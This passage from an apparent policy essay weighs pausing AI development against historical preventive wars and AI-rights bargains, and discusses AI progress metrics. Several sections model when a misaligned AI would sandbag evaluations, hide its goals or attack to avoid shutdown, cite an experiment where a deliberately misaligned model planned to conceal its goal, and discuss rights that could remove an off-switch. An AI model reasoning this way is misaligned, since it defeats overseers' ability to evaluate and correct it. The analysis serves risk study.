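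The best systems to study may also exist only briefly. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year, and faster if AI systems speed up the research. Companies would have to recognise the right moment within a few months and stop when the commercial value of continuing was greatest. A late pause therefore depends on earlier preparations, including agreements with rivals and protection against theft.

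### Never starting again

Some people oppose an early stop because they fear it would become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* points to the bans on human cloning and heritable gene editing, which may never be lifted unless they become impossible to enforce.

Bostrom describes two ways a temporary pause could go on without anyone intending it. People may keep postponing a frightening step, like a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. Or the people in charge may always be healthy and middle-aged, so each new group is content to wait some decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more about it happening under a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

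In November 2026 wolajacy argued that now may be the best chance people will ever have to build superintelligence. The argument assumes that investors would stay away after a pause. It also leaves out progress in algorithms, which would slow if researchers left the field, though what they had already found would still make a restart cheaper. The bans on cloning are also a weak precedent, since few companies or armies gain much from cloning people, while many would gain from more capable AI.

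The fear that a pause would never end still deserves some weight. Suppose a pause would cut the risk from 20% to 5%. On Bostrom's figures, and ignoring deaths during the pause, people now alive should accept it only if the chance of a permanent ban is below about 16%. If Grace is right that people would probably restart fairly soon, the pause is worthwhile. But a 50-year halt is almost as bad as a permanent one for someone aged 60 today, while later generations would lose greatly only if nobody ever restarted. The chance of a halt that is in effect permanent is therefore higher for people now alive than for humanity as a whole.

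Bostrom also warns that if people pause too early and nothing happens, they may decide the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help more. But an early pause could make a later one easier, because governments would already have inspectors, laws and agreements in place. His other warnings, such as the risk that work moves to military projects or uncooperative countries, apply to a late pause too. They could be more serious then, because the systems moved out of sight would be more dangerous.

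## The case against acting from fear of decline

People who want to halt AI now and people who would wait until the last safe moment both assume that humans are losing power to AI and have to act while they still can. Some critics suspect that no such window for action exists, some would put more effort into helping society adapt, and some would rather give AI systems a reason to remain peaceful. Several of these critics would still support limits on AI.

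### Whether the window is real

Van Evera's lecture notes quote Otto von Bismarck, who led Prussia and then Germany from 1862 to 1890, as saying that to start a preventive war is usually to "commit suicide from fear of death". A state that starts such a war may bring on the defeat it feared. Van Evera thinks that most windows, and most advantages of striking first, are imagined.

Humans could be wrong to think they have a window against AI if progress levels off before the point of no return, or if more capable systems turn out to have little power over people. Goldstein's analysis suggests how people could make the second mistake. He cites Levy's observation that leaders treat the speed of a rival's rise as a sign of how far it will go. AI systems have improved quickly on standard tests, but Goldstein points out that nobody knows how to convert a percentage of correct answers into a probability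 of winning a conflict, so test scores may be poor evidence that a window exists.

Humans could also fear AI too little. Goldstein expects many people to assume that AI agents will always be docile, and so to treat human victory as certain. The historical cases mostly concern leaders who feared a rival too much, so they are a poor guide to how often people make this mistake.

Some windows have also been real, and the force of Bismarck's warning depends on how much harm the early action could do. A lost war can destroy a state, whereas a halt in training delays some benefits. Even if only one perceived window in ten is real, the six-month halt in the earlier example is worthwhile, provided that a halt during a real window has more than a 6% chance of preventing the loss. The warning applies much better to sabotaging a rival country's data centres or attacking an AI system that can fight back.

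### Adapting to AI

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They call AI transformative, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They would ask how to make the trials faster without making them less safe.

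They criticise the belief that superintelligence will overcome every such obstacle. They say many AI chief executives hold this belief, as do some of the industry's harshest critics, who therefore see slower progress as the main protection. They also reject the opposite belief, that technology must always fit existing professions and rules. They accept that slowing down can buy valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

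They prioritize resilience, meaning society's ability to adapt to shocks and limit harm. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think aligning models or stopping their spread will be enough. Secure software and good disease surveillance would help against a dangerous model no matter who built it, whereas halting new training would do little about models already in circulation.

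In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species. If they are right, Van Evera's theory hardly applies, because AI is a technology that people use well or badly and there is no rising side. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explains that "normal" was not meant to trivialise the task of adapting, and that resilience is intended for catastrophic risks as well as more diffuse ones.

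Recursive self-improvement is the main threat to this view. The journalist Derek Thompson calls the 2025 essay one of the best and wisest pieces he has seen about AI, and notes that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whose jobs once seemed vulnerable. But he also asks what happens if the essay is wrong and AI that writes its own code starts a cycle of improvement. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, but even if true, this is not evidence against the essay's argument.

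Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously and want to measure progress towards it. In their first tests, AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. The researchers see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. This is useful evidence against imminent runaway self-improvement, but we can't infer much from it about models a year or two from now. The researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly.

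Even if social change is slow, that slowness may not protect people from a sudden jump in capability. A drug company has to wait for a clinical trial, but an AI system that breaks into computers needs nobody's approval. The obstacles that delay AI's benefits may therefore delay its harms much less.

Resilience also has to keep up with growth in AI capability. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, defences that double the level at which humans would lose control delay that loss by only 3.6 months. To delay it by three years, they would have to raise that level about a thousandfold, but only 32-fold if capability doubled every 7.2 months. Resilience is therefore much more useful when progress is slower, which is a reason to combine it with pacing.

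### Why the two sides might fail to make a deal

Goldstein thinks the shift in power towards AI is real, but he looks for ways to keep the peace. Besides the power shift, he identifies two causes of war that would be unusually strong between humans and AI systems.

Disagreement about who would win can prevent a bargain. In the bargaining model, the pot is worth 1 and a war destroys a fifth of it. If humans put their chance of winning at 0.9, they expect 0.72 from fighting. If the AI side puts its own chance at 0.5, it expects 0.4. Together they expect 1.12, more than the whole pot, so no split satisfies both. Such disagreements are likely because AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and the two sides may analyse the same evidence differently.

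A war between humans and AI systems may lack shared limits. Human enemies often contain a war by recognising the same boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians. These boundaries work partly because each side has something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or cities to protect, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. A conflict could then become total even if both sides wanted to contain it.

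Besides limits on how fast AI improves, Goldstein proposes three kinds of remedy:

- **Measurement.** Researchers would develop better tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, study how AI systems work internally and run war games.
- **Shared limits.** Developers would keep civilian and military AI systems clearly separate. Humans might even give AI systems a territory of their own, and Goldstein mentions Antarctica.
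- **Political inclusion.** AI systems would become citizens of existing democracies or form a democratic state, since democracies almost never fight each other.

Slower progress and better measurement would be useful even if AI systems turned out to have no hostile aims. Political inclusion is much riskier. The evidence that democracies keep the peace comes entirely from human states. People can also copy an AI system cheaply, so giving each copy a vote could soon leave human voters in the minority. Territory and citizenship would also be hard to take back if the systems proved hostile.

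### The attack-or-ignore game

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a different settlement, based on trade. They begin with a game between humans and an AI system that has conflicting goals and roughly human-level power. Each side can attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes switching the system off, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI system, it means permanently preventing humans from pursuing their goals. The payoffs are:

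| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side ignores it, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the other side attacks, 1,000 instead of 0. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters, and that order depends on the assumption that an attacker has a large advantage over a side that only defends itself.

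Promising not to delete the system would be an unreliable way to avoid a fight. In one version of the game, legal protection gives an AI system 1,500 for obeying human demands, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and leaves humans with 3,500. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to satisfy both sides, because the system needs more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the system alone. Humans could also withdraw the protection later, especially if they feared that the system was becoming stronger.

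A contract not to fight would fail too, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. For example, an AI system could design a vaccine in return for computing power. Each trade in their model is worth only 3 to each side, but after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack.

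Humans might still have something to sell even if AI became better at every task. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour still gains by paying an accountant $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost work. An AI system might pay people to maintain its computers for the same reason. It would gain from this only while it had better uses for its own resources and people didn't consume too much of what it needed, such as energy.

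Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems rights to self-improvement, unsupervised copying and broad privacy, since each could help a system gain power unnoticed. They take no firm position on political rights. They also think property would make it possible to punish AI systems, because a system that expects deletion anyway has nothing to lose by breaking the law.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and would give AI systems an inalienable right to own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers they need to exist. That right could rule out the off-switch that a halt may depend on. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) tries to avoid this by balancing rights against safety and requiring due process. It concedes that humans may find it easier to switch off a system without rights, but argues that advanced systems may cooperate less if people treat them as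 objects to delete at will. But due process would add to the response lag, perhaps too much for a fast-moving emergency.

### How an expected strike changes the rising side

A rising power that expects a preventive attack may strike first. Goldstein adds that both sides have reasons to misrepresent their strength. Van Evera's notes describe states that hid their abilities to keep the advantage of surprise, as China did before fighting the United States in 1950 and Egypt did before attacking Israel in 1973. Because their opponents didn't know about these forces, they weren't deterred by them.

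Triggers could create a similar problem. If an AI system knew that a high test score would lead to retraining or shutdown that would frustrate its goals, it would have a reason to score low. In an Anthropic experiment that Salib and Goldstein cite, researchers deliberately made a version of Claude misaligned, and it reasoned that it should hide its goal until it had passed its evaluations. The experiment shows that a model can reason this way, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model.

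Whether a system would hide or attack depends on its strength. Suppose it would win a conflict now with probability p₁ and later with a higher probability p₂, and there is a chance s that humans will shut it down in the meantime. Waiting gives it a (1 − s) × p₂ chance of winning. It does better to attack now only if s is greater than 1 − p₁/p₂. With p₂ at 0.9:

- A weak system, with p₁ at 0.1, should wait unless a shutdown is at least 89% likely.
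- A strong system, with p₁ at 0.6, should attack if a shutdown is more than 33% likely.

Threatening a weak system therefore mainly encourages it to hide, but a strong one may respond by attacking. This is a reason to be careful about late shutdowns, but hardly an objection to stopping before anyone builds a system that could fight back.

Van Evera says that wars in which each side attacks because it fears the other will attack out of fear almost never happen, perhaps because states seldom see themselves as threatening. AI systems may be different, since people publish their fears of AI and their plans for shutting it down, and developers train models on such texts.

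### Whether a bargain would last

A bargain that suits a weak AI system may not suit a strong one. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would no longer protect humans from a system that needed nothing from them and could defeat them with almost no loss to itself. They think a system would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. But the prospect of a system becoming that powerful can undermine the bargain much earlier.

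Suppose each round of trade takes a day, so 1,667 rounds take about four and a half years. If trade has a constant daily chance of ending for good, after which the AI system gains nothing more, the system's expected gains fall below 5,000 once that chance exceeds 0.06%, or about 20% a year. A system that expected a higher chance than this would do better to launch a surprise attack now, and humans would have the same incentive. A known end date would be worse still, because each side would want to attack just before it, then just before the other side did, and so on back to the present.

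Even when trade is worth more than war, mutual attack remains a stable outcome in the model, since a side that expects an attack should attack too. Legal rights could help both sides expect peace, but only if each believes the other will keep to the arrangement.

*Against Coercion* suggests that superintelligent systems would stay loyal to a social contract partly because it would protect them from each other. That gives them a reason to have some contract, but they could agree on one that leaves humans out.

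Salib and Goldstein would also place duties on AI systems, such as a ban on improving themselves without human oversight. Humans would have to remain strong enough to enforce these duties, so the settlement depends on limiting AI power. Salib and Goldstein say that a ban on building such systems until alignment improves might be wise if it were feasible, and they ask what to do if it isn't. They also consider current systems too weak for the game to apply, because humans can still switch them off. Their proposal is therefore mainly a plan for living with powerful AI if humans don't stop in time, and it is a weak argument against stopping while they can.

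## When declining powers in history acted too early or too late

Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 attacked before their rivals could grow stronger, and both lost. Britain and France let Germany rearm in the 1930s and had to fight it later. The United States let the Soviet Union and China build nuclear weapons and did not go to war with either afterward. In several of these cases, a declining power correctly saw that a rival was gaining on it but mistakenly believed that an attack would help.

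### Germany in 1914

In 1914 both Russia and France were enlarging their armies. That July Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, argued that Germany would never again have such a good chance in a war, according to Van Evera. Bethmann-Hollweg, the chancellor, admitted in early 1918 that the war had been preventive in a sense. His generals had told him that Germany could still fight in 1914 without being defeated, but not two years later.

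Germany backed an Austrian attack on Serbia and accepted the risk of a wider war, partly because its leaders hoped Britain would stay out. In late July diplomats worked on a plan for Austria to occupy Belgrade, the Serbian capital, and stop there. The Kaiser and the British government supported it by 29 July, and the Russian foreign minister backed something similar a day later. But Russia had already begun to prepare its army, partly because its generals knew that Germany was considering a preventive war. When this news reached Berlin on 30 July, Bethmann-Hollweg gave up his late attempt to restrain Austria. Germany's fear of decline had made Russia afraid of an attack, and Russia's preparations gave the German generals a reason to hurry.

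The shift in power between Germany and Russia was real, and *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee, 2006) counts them among the pairs of great powers whose relative economic size changed by at least a fifth in about a decade. Germany's opportunity to win by attacking was much more doubtful. Generals on both sides thought attacking was easy, and the French commander warned his government that each day's delay in mobilising would lose 15 to 20 kilometres of territory. Van Evera suggests that a tenth of that would have been more realistic. Germany did defeat Russia, which left the war in 1918, but it could not defeat the coalition its attack had brought together.

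Historians disagree about how much the fear of decline mattered. A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Marc Trachtenberg notes that most diplomatic historians have given military timing only a marginal role, and Stephen Peter Rosen blames ambition for the war of 1914. Germany's restraint in 1905 supports the doubters, because it had a better chance to attack then, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and faced a revolution. Fear of decline helps explain why German leaders would not wait any longer in 1914, but it can't be the whole cause of the war.

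### Japan in 1941

Japan's window was larger. Japan had begun a secret naval build-up in 1937, and the United States responded in earnest only after the fall of France in 1940. This gave Japan a lead in the Pacific that would disappear between 1942 and 1944. German victories in Europe had left French and Dutch colonies in Asia almost undefended, and Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 reduced the danger of a Soviet attack from the north.

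In July 1941, the United States cut off Japan's oil. The navy depended on oil, and Japan's stocks would last two years at most. Hideki Tojo, the general who became prime minister that October, said Japan would be "a third-class nation after two or three years if we just sat tight".

Time pressure made Japan's decision on war worse. In early September the Liaison Conference, Japan's top policy group, gave itself until 10 October to decide. It missed that date, but in late October the army's chief of staff still refused four or five more days of study. A week later two ministers asked for one extra day to think. Van Evera finds no sign that the group ever seriously discussed whether Japan could win against a country with about ten times its industrial power. The navy did not tell the group about its plan to attack Pearl Harbor, and some officials said after the war that they would have opposed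 the attack.

Japan's leaders were right to fear a loss of power, but their own policy had partly caused it. The United States had imposed the oil embargo in response to Japanese expansion, so Japan might have got its oil back by giving up some of its conquests. But its leaders doubted that the Americans would keep such a bargain once the United States was stronger. The attack on Pearl Harbor succeeded tactically but turned the American public decisively in favour of war.

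Japan might have decided not to attack if it had waited a few months. Its plan assumed that Germany would win in Europe, and the German advance stalled outside Moscow in the same week that Japan attacked. Van Evera thinks that if Japan and the United States had avoided war until the spring of 1942, they might never have fought. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics and the psychology of Japan's leaders. Van Evera considers these explanations too weak on their own, but they are compatible with his. Japan's closing window of opportunity explains why it hurried, while domestic politics may explain why withdrawing from its conquests seemed worse than fighting.

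### Osirak and Iran

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that France was building in Iraq. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without the strike, Saddam Hussein would have produced several atomic bombs and Israel would have been lost. Many American officials later credited the strike for the fact that Iraq had no bomb during the 1991 Gulf War. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that it had delayed Iraq by up to 15 years.

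The political scientist Dan Reiter doubts this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. The reactor was a type that produces plutonium inefficiently, and estimates of how much it could make differed eightfold. An advanced bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium, and a simpler one needs more.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kilograms |
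|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

All these figures assume that Iraq could have avoided detection. The US Congressional Research Service thought that even undetected, Iraq would probably have needed 10 to 30 years to produce a single warhead. To get enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraqi workers would have had to move radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, while French technicians worked at the site every day. The reactor would also have used up extra fuel, which France supplied and could have withheld. Roger Richter, a former inspector, objected that Iraq could block inspections, as it had for some months in 1980. Reiter replies that French technicians stayed on site then and that inspectors later accounted for all the fuel.

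The strike may also have made Iraq more determined. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes from new Iraqi sources that it triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Reiter reports that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon as early as December 1979. They could both be right if that order had led to little organised work before the strike. Braut-Hegghammer also finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Israel had destroyed a reactor that outsiders could watch, and Iraq replaced it with a programme they mostly could not see. If Reiter is right that the reactor posed little danger, this left Israel worse off.

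Israel and the United States have since attacked Iran's much larger nuclear programme. Israel went to war in June 2025 to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Israeli officials called the attack preemptive, though it was preventive by the usual definitions. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The American government's stated aims included keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon and forestalling Iranian retaliation against American bases after an expected Israeli attack. On the second rationale, the prospect of a preventive Israeli strike gave the United States a reason to strike preemptively.

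The first war evidently didn't settle the matter, since the attackers returned less than nine months later. Its effect on Iran's long-term intentions will be harder to judge. In Iraq's case, outsiders learned the scale of the secret programme only after the 1991 war, ten years after the strike on Osirak. Before the wars with Iran, Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Iran would be a harder target than Iraq because it had at least six important sites instead of one. The International Security policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes may halt a programme temporarily but also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

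### Britain and France in the 1930s

Britain and France are the standard example of acting too late. Van Evera's figures for defence spending show how quickly they lost their lead:

| Year | Combined British and French spending compared with Germany's |
|---|---|
| 1930 | About six times as much |
| 1933 | About twice as much |
| 1935 | Less, for the first time |
| 1937–38 | About half as much |
| 1939 | Still less, but catching up |

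Hitler knew Germany was vulnerable in the early years and took care to appear harmless. In May 1933 he said his great task was to secure peace in the world. Joseph Goebbels, his propaganda minister, later said that France should have attacked while Germany was weak, and that the Nazis had got through the danger by keeping their opponents guessing.

Invading Germany in 1933 would have looked like aggression against a nearly disarmed country, and if it had succeeded, nobody would have known what it prevented. But France and Britain had milder options, such as enforcing the treaty limits on German forces. These were least risky early on, when there was the least evidence of danger, and by the time Hitler's aims were plain, acting meant fighting a strong army.

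Historians disagree about whether the later delay was also a mistake. The traditional view is that British leaders misread Hitler and hoped that concessions would satisfy him. The political scientists Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argue that British leaders understood the danger and made concessions to buy time for rearmament. Economic figures support Ripsman and Levy's view for 1938. In 1929 Britain and France together had 17% of the world's manufacturing output, against 11% for Germany, so they could expect to overtake Germany again once fully mobilised. Hitler thought so too, and told his generals in August 1939 that conditions would be less favourable in two or three years.

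But Germany also gained from the delay. The French chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, argued that month that waiting wouldn't help because Germany would soon control Polish and Romanian resources. France still fell in 1940, but Britain had used the extra time to improve its air defences and held out.

A country that delays acting against a rival benefits only if it uses the time better than the rival does. For Britain and France, waiting was probably a mistake in 1933, when they were losing strength relative to Germany. It was easier to defend in 1938, when they could expect to recover.

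### The Soviet and Chinese bombs

After 1945 some prominent Americans, including the mathematician John von Neumann, wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal. In a July 1950 poll, 14% of Americans favoured declaring war at once. The argument for attacking early depended on the belief that war was certain to come.

From 1950 to 1954 the United States more than tripled its defence spending, from $13.1 billion to $46.6 billion, and gained a large but temporary lead. It became bolder as its strength grew. In 1950–51 its planners did not intend to force their way into West Berlin if the Soviet Union cut it off, but from 1952 they did, and they planned for general war if Soviet forces attacked the city. President Eisenhower raised the question of preventive war several times, but by late 1954 he had approved a policy that rejected it.

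Van Evera gives two reasons for this restraint besides the prospect of parity and the toll of a war. American leaders thought their allies would disapprove, and Soviet policy softened after Stalin's death in 1953, which made war seem less inevitable.

President Kennedy faced a similar choice over China in the early 1960s. Fuhrmann reports that the options included using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese nuclear sites and sending in saboteurs from Taiwan. The United States held back, partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Less than eight years later, an American president visited Beijing and the two countries began to cooperate against the Soviet Union, so the quarrel that had made a Chinese bomb so frightening became much less important.

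Waiting carried risks. Stalin endorsed North Korea's invasion of the South less than a year after the first Soviet nuclear test, and the Cuban missile crisis brought the two superpowers close to war in 1962. Still, those who thought a major war was certain were wrong, and following their advice would have started one.

### Why leaders act too early

Leaders who strike early often overestimate how well the attack will go. German leaders in 1914 expected a quick victory and hoped that Britain would stay neutral, and Japan's leaders in 1941 never properly examined their chances. Dan Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, reports that countries that started major wars won 73% of them in the nineteenth century but only 33% after 1945. This decline suggests that attackers have become worse at judging their chances, but the figures cover attacks of all kinds, so they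 don't show that preventive attackers did especially badly.

Lee thinks declining states are tempted into war mainly by plans for a quick victory. He distinguishes manoeuvre, in which an army gets around or through the enemy's line and paralyses it from behind, from attrition, in which it wears the enemy down in battle. Manoeuvre makes war more attractive to a declining state in three ways. It promises a short war with few losses. It stops working once the rival has enough troops to close the gaps in its defence, so the declining state has a reason to attack before then. It also relies on surprise, so the rival does not know how strong the declining state is and offers too little to keep the peace.

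Short windows also leave leaders too little time to learn the risks of acting. In September 1950 American and South Korean forces routed the North Korean army, and the United States had a brief chance to destroy it before it regrouped. President Truman decided within twelve days to send troops into North Korea, before China had given a clear warning. American commanders then advanced so fast that they left their forces exposed, and in November China inflicted what Van Evera calls the worst ground defeat in American military history.

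### Why leaders wait too long

Acting early is sure to require sacrifices now, while the danger is uncertain and someone else may have to face it. David Edelstein, another political scientist, argues that leaders with short time horizons often prefer to cooperate with a rising power and put off confronting it. This is reasonable when nobody knows what the rising power wants, but it also means that leaders tend to wait while the danger is easiest to stop.

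Governments also hope that others will act for them. Fuhrmann's history of nuclear programmes contains several such attempts:

- Israel proposed joint strikes on Iraq to Iran in 1977, and Iran was not interested.
- In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States for help in attacking a South African plant, without success.
- India planned in the 1980s to attack Pakistan's enrichment plant together with Israel, but called the raid off at the last minute.
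- In 2007 Israel asked the United States to bomb a Syrian reactor. President Bush declined because of the political cost.

Israel eventually destroyed both the Iraqi and Syrian reactors itself. In the other two cases, the programme continued and produced nuclear weapons. Seeking a partner spreads the burden and blame, but it also lets another government stop the plan.

Some scholars think domestic politics explains restraint, because democratic voters dislike starting wars. Israel's attacks on its neighbours in 1956, 1967 and 1981 count against a strict version of this claim. Fuhrmann finds a clearer pattern among the targets, since every country without nuclear weapons whose nuclear programme was attacked was non-democratic, although democracies such as Australia, India and France also considered building the bomb. Statistical research he summarises, including some of his own with Sarah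 Kreps, finds that attacks are more likely when the two countries have a history of violent conflict and the target is highly authoritarian. Leaders apparently respond to what they think a rival will do with its power as well as to how fast that power is growing.

### How often declining states attack

Estimates of how common these wars are range from almost none to almost all. Van Evera cites a study by Reiter, who found that only three of 67 wars since 1815 were preemptive and concluded that such wars "almost never happen". Van Evera replies that a cause of three major wars in 180 years deserves respect, and he would add two or three more wars to the list.

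Lindley examined 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 and estimated that 29% were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19% to 33%. His databases do not record motives, so he counted a war as preemptive or preventive if a country satisfied with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. This method cannot separate preemptive from preventive wars, and it may miss wars started by countries such as Japan in 1941, which feared decline but also wanted to conquer territory. Taylor's claim that every great-power war of his period was preventive uses a looser standard, under which fear of decline can be just one of several causes. Richard Ned Lebow and other sceptics doubt that states act on windows of opportunity very often.

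Lindley also found that countries starting preemptive or preventive wars had less than half the power of the countries they attacked. This is surprising because in Goldstein's model a side with even odds should never start a preventive war. Many of these attackers may have waited until their position was desperate, relied on surprise, or misjudged their chances.

All these counts begin with wars, so they can't show how often a power shift passes peacefully. Lee began with the shifts instead. He took twelve pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1945 in which relative economic size changed sharply, and chose them without regard to whether war followed. The results divide by the declining side's military strategy:

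| Declining side's strategy | Declining side attacked | Rising side attacked | No war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attrition | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Every declining state with a plan for a quick victory used it. But the decision to attack might have come first, since a government that means to attack has reason to develop such a plan. Lee answers that states can't always get the strategy they want, because manoeuvre warfare takes good intelligence and unusually able officers.

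The results suggest that waiting is also risky. In four of the six cases where the declining state did not attack, the rising state later did. But declining states that attacked did worse. They ended on the winning side in only one of six cases, Japan in 1904. All four that were attacked ended on the winning side, although Germany overran France in 1940. Countries that wait may find allies more easily than countries that strike first.

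However, the sample is effectively smaller than twelve cases, because eight of the ten wars in the table belong to the two world wars and their outcomes are far from independent. If the First World War had gone differently, four of the twelve cases would have changed.

### The wars that never happened

Preventive wars that leaders considered and rejected leave less evidence than those they fought. Fuhrmann lists more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons, many made during wars already under way. He also lists many attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's main nuclear site in 1967, the Soviet Union thought about striking China in 1969, and the United States considered bombing North Korea in 1994 before reaching a temporary agreement.

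Rivals at some point considered striking the Soviet Union, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea but held back. All seven had nuclear weapons or went on to build them, and none has used them in war. This is limited evidence that patience is safe. If each decision to hold back carried an independent 10% chance of a later nuclear attack, there would still be a 48% chance of seeing no attacks. If each carried a 30% chance, the chance of seeing none would fall to 8%. The record therefore counts against very high risks but is quite compatible with a risk that most people would find unacceptable.

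Successful prevention is just as hard to recognise. If France had invaded Germany and removed Hitler in 1933, historians might now call the war needless. Experts still disagree about the Osirak strike after more than forty years because nobody can observe what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor.

### Which lessons apply to AI

An essay from the Carnegie Council, an institute for ethics in international affairs, calls preventive war almost always a bad choice because leaders can rarely be certain that a later war is inevitable. Temporarily halting AI training does far less harm than a war, so people could reasonably do it with much less certainty.

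The history of Osirak is more relevant to governments that might attack another country's AI projects. A large data centre, like a reactor, is easy to find and hit, but after an attack the country could spread its work over smaller, hidden sites and pursue it with more determination, as Iraq did. Reiter's account also supports inspection over force, since foreign technicians would probably have noticed the physical work needed to make a bomb, which was hard to hide. Inspectors may have more trouble with AI, because people can copy and move a trained model without moving any equipment.

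Britain's experience suggests that delay helps a side only if it will gain on its rival in the meantime. Britain and France could expect to regain their lead because their economies were larger. Humans have no such reserve of strength to help them automatically, so slowing AI down benefits them only if safety research and their means of control improve faster than AI does during the delay. The case of 1933 also applies fairly directly to AI. Acting was easiest when the danger was hardest to prove, and a rising power that understood this had every reason to seem peaceful.

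The Cold War is only partly reassuring as a precedent for AI. American leaders could tolerate a Soviet bomb because they expected equality, with each side still able to destroy the other if attacked. People who fear a point of no return with AI expect to lose all means of resisting, a much worse prospect than the one Eisenhower accepted. The United States and China also had time to find a shared interest in opposing the Soviet Union. Humans and AI systems might find shared interests too, but humans would be relying on them without the deterrent that protected each side in the Cold War.

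Japan's leaders in 1941 and Truman in 1950 acted hastily, which also supports Carlsmith's argument for preparing a halt in advance. If governments had settled beforehand what evidence would justify a halt and who would order it, they would have fewer questions to decide under pressure.

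## How fast AI gains on humans, and how well this can be forecast

Defence budgets show fairly well how quickly Germany overtook Britain and France in the 1930s. Nobody has as good a measure of how quickly AI is gaining on humans. Researchers mostly track test scores, which can rise much faster than AI's power in the real world. People's ability to stop AI systems could also fall even if test scores stayed flat.

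### Test scores

The best-known measure is the task time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They timed skilled people on software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and estimated the length of task that each model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year.

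These hours are easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that they have clear instructions and results a program can score. The people METR timed knew little about each project beforehand, so they worked more like new hires than experienced staff. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

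The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human task times. These errors changed the doubling time by no more than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of progress at the present rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would also distort the doubling time.

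Other measures disagree about whether progress has recently sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. But two broader capability indexes show no such acceleration, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, which loss does not capture.

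In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) gives a simpler explanation for the fall in loss, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of improvements arrived together. If so, the fall is largely a one-off and a poor guide to next year.

The physician and forecaster's problem of units also applies here.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI test scores can usually rank models, but that one more point may mean a small gain in ability or a huge one. Pain ratings from one to ten have the same limit, since they show a doctor which pain is worse but not how many times worse. A sevenfold acceleration in one score therefore need not mean the same acceleration in anything that affects human control.

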